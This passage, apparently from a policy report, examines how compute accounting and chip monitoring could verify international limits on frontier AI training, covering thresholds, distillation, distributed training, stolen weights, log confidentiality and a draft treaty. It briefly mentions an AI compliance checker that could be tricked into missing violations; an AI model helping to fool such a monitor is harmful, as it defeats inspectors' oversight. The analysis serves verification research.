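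| Voluntary reports by states | Extra disclosures by developers about computing use, incidents and tests | Medium |
| List of all nuclear material at a plant | Confidential list of all hardware at a data centre | Low |

The hardware list most resembles material accountancy, yet Krawec rates it lowest of the three. A developer could write the list, but no international body has the power to demand it, check it and keep it confidential. Independent researchers could start a public database now without anyone's permission, but it would contain only what companies had published or failed to hide.

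### A count of operations can miss the danger

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could pose systemic risks. Like the American export threshold, this threshold can miss a small model trained for a dangerous task. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer, or retrain it for a new purpose. Ansari says such retraining typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation.

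A developer could also train a large model, never release it, and distil it into a smaller one below the limit. A rule covering only released models would miss this. Compute accounting would be more likely to detect it, because training the large model would still have used millions of chip-days.

Baker and colleagues reply that inspectors can use the number of operations to find the models that matter, then test those models on trusted machines, without treating the number itself as a measure of danger. This is a good answer to the objection that small models can be more dangerous than large ones, as long as the dangerous ones take enough computation to be noticed. But inspectors then need a reliable test of danger, which counting was supposed to make unnecessary. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to turn a goal such as preventing harm into precise technical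 rules.

### The threshold keeps falling

If better algorithms kept halving the required computation every eight months, as they did from 2012 to 2023, the number of chips needed for the example run would fall from 26,000 to about 3,300 after two years and about 400 after four. A facility with 400 chips would be nearly impossible to pick out from a satellite.

Training is also becoming easier to spread across locations. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers on different continents, according to Ansari. One such project exchanged results only every 38 minutes, which is much less conspicuous than the constant traffic inside a data centre. It isn't clear that distributed training can keep up with the leading models, but it might not have to if the threshold keeps falling.

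Baker and colleagues accept that inspectors probably can't keep any particular ability rare forever. They want verification to cover the newest and most capable models, so that governments can understand what these models do and prepare defences before the same abilities spread. Restricting chip production could give governments more time, but with serious drawbacks.

Governments could also restrict the research that makes training cheaper, but this would be difficult to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the improvements behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the improvements took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small. However, researchers often need larger experiments to learn whether an idea works at full scale, and those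 would be easier to notice.

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance. One is an AI system that reads a company's code and reports only suspected violations, which would keep most of the code from human inspectors. The inspectors would still have to know that the company had shown the system all the code and that nobody had tricked it into missing a violation.

### A stolen model needs no training run

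Compute accounting is designed to catch someone training a dangerous model, but a thief can run a stolen copy without training anything. Stored at lower precision, the trillion-weight model takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on eight H100 chips, which are almost impossible to detect compared with the 26,000 chips used to train it.

A thief would need many more chips to serve millions of people or run a huge number of copies, and inspectors might notice those chips. Baker and colleagues also suggest that chip features or network taps could help keep weights encrypted so that only approved chips can decrypt them. That would make theft harder but wouldn't help once somebody had an unencrypted copy. A developer would therefore have to guard its weights just as carefully under a chip-counting treaty as it does now.

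### What the logs give away

Daley worries that records of chip use could reveal when a laboratory's next model is due. The same worry applies to military work. A data centre might run weapons research alongside weather forecasts or drug simulations, and its owner would have to account for these jobs too, since any of them could be a cover for training a model.

Baker and colleagues would keep the details on trusted machines and release little more than a verdict. They argue that a list of who owns which chips is less sensitive than a record of what the chips did, because rivals can't use the list to build a model. Leaving small clusters out of the system would also protect universities and ordinary businesses.

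This works best when the evidence is clear. If it is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors ask for explanations, run a focused investigation or demand more intrusive checks. An innocent state might then have to reveal the most information at a time when its rival is especially suspicious of it.

A trusted third party could inspect instead, but it would probably take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services.

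### Physical access under a draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put much less weight on confidentiality in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is about a ninetieth of the computation used in the example run, and less than they estimate it took to train DeepSeek's R1 model.

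Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the upper limit, but 18 days to reach the lower one. They would also be more than enough to run the stolen trillion-weight model.

Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuing physical access at first to the chips in monitored facilities, because they think reliable checks probably require it. They hope tamper-resistant features in the chips can later replace some of these inspections. A technical body would coordinate the checks under an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The treaty would also support both governments' own efforts to verify compliance.

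This might make cheating harder to hide, but it could also expose sensitive information to the two governments best placed to use it. A developer in a third country might reasonably object that its largest competitors are based in those two countries. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk of leaks but consider it worth taking because they believe continuing the race to superintelligence could lead to human extinction.

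The ban would make some of the secrets less valuable, since a rival that learned a better training method couldn't legally use it to build a larger model. The rival could still use it in secret, or wait until the treaty ended.
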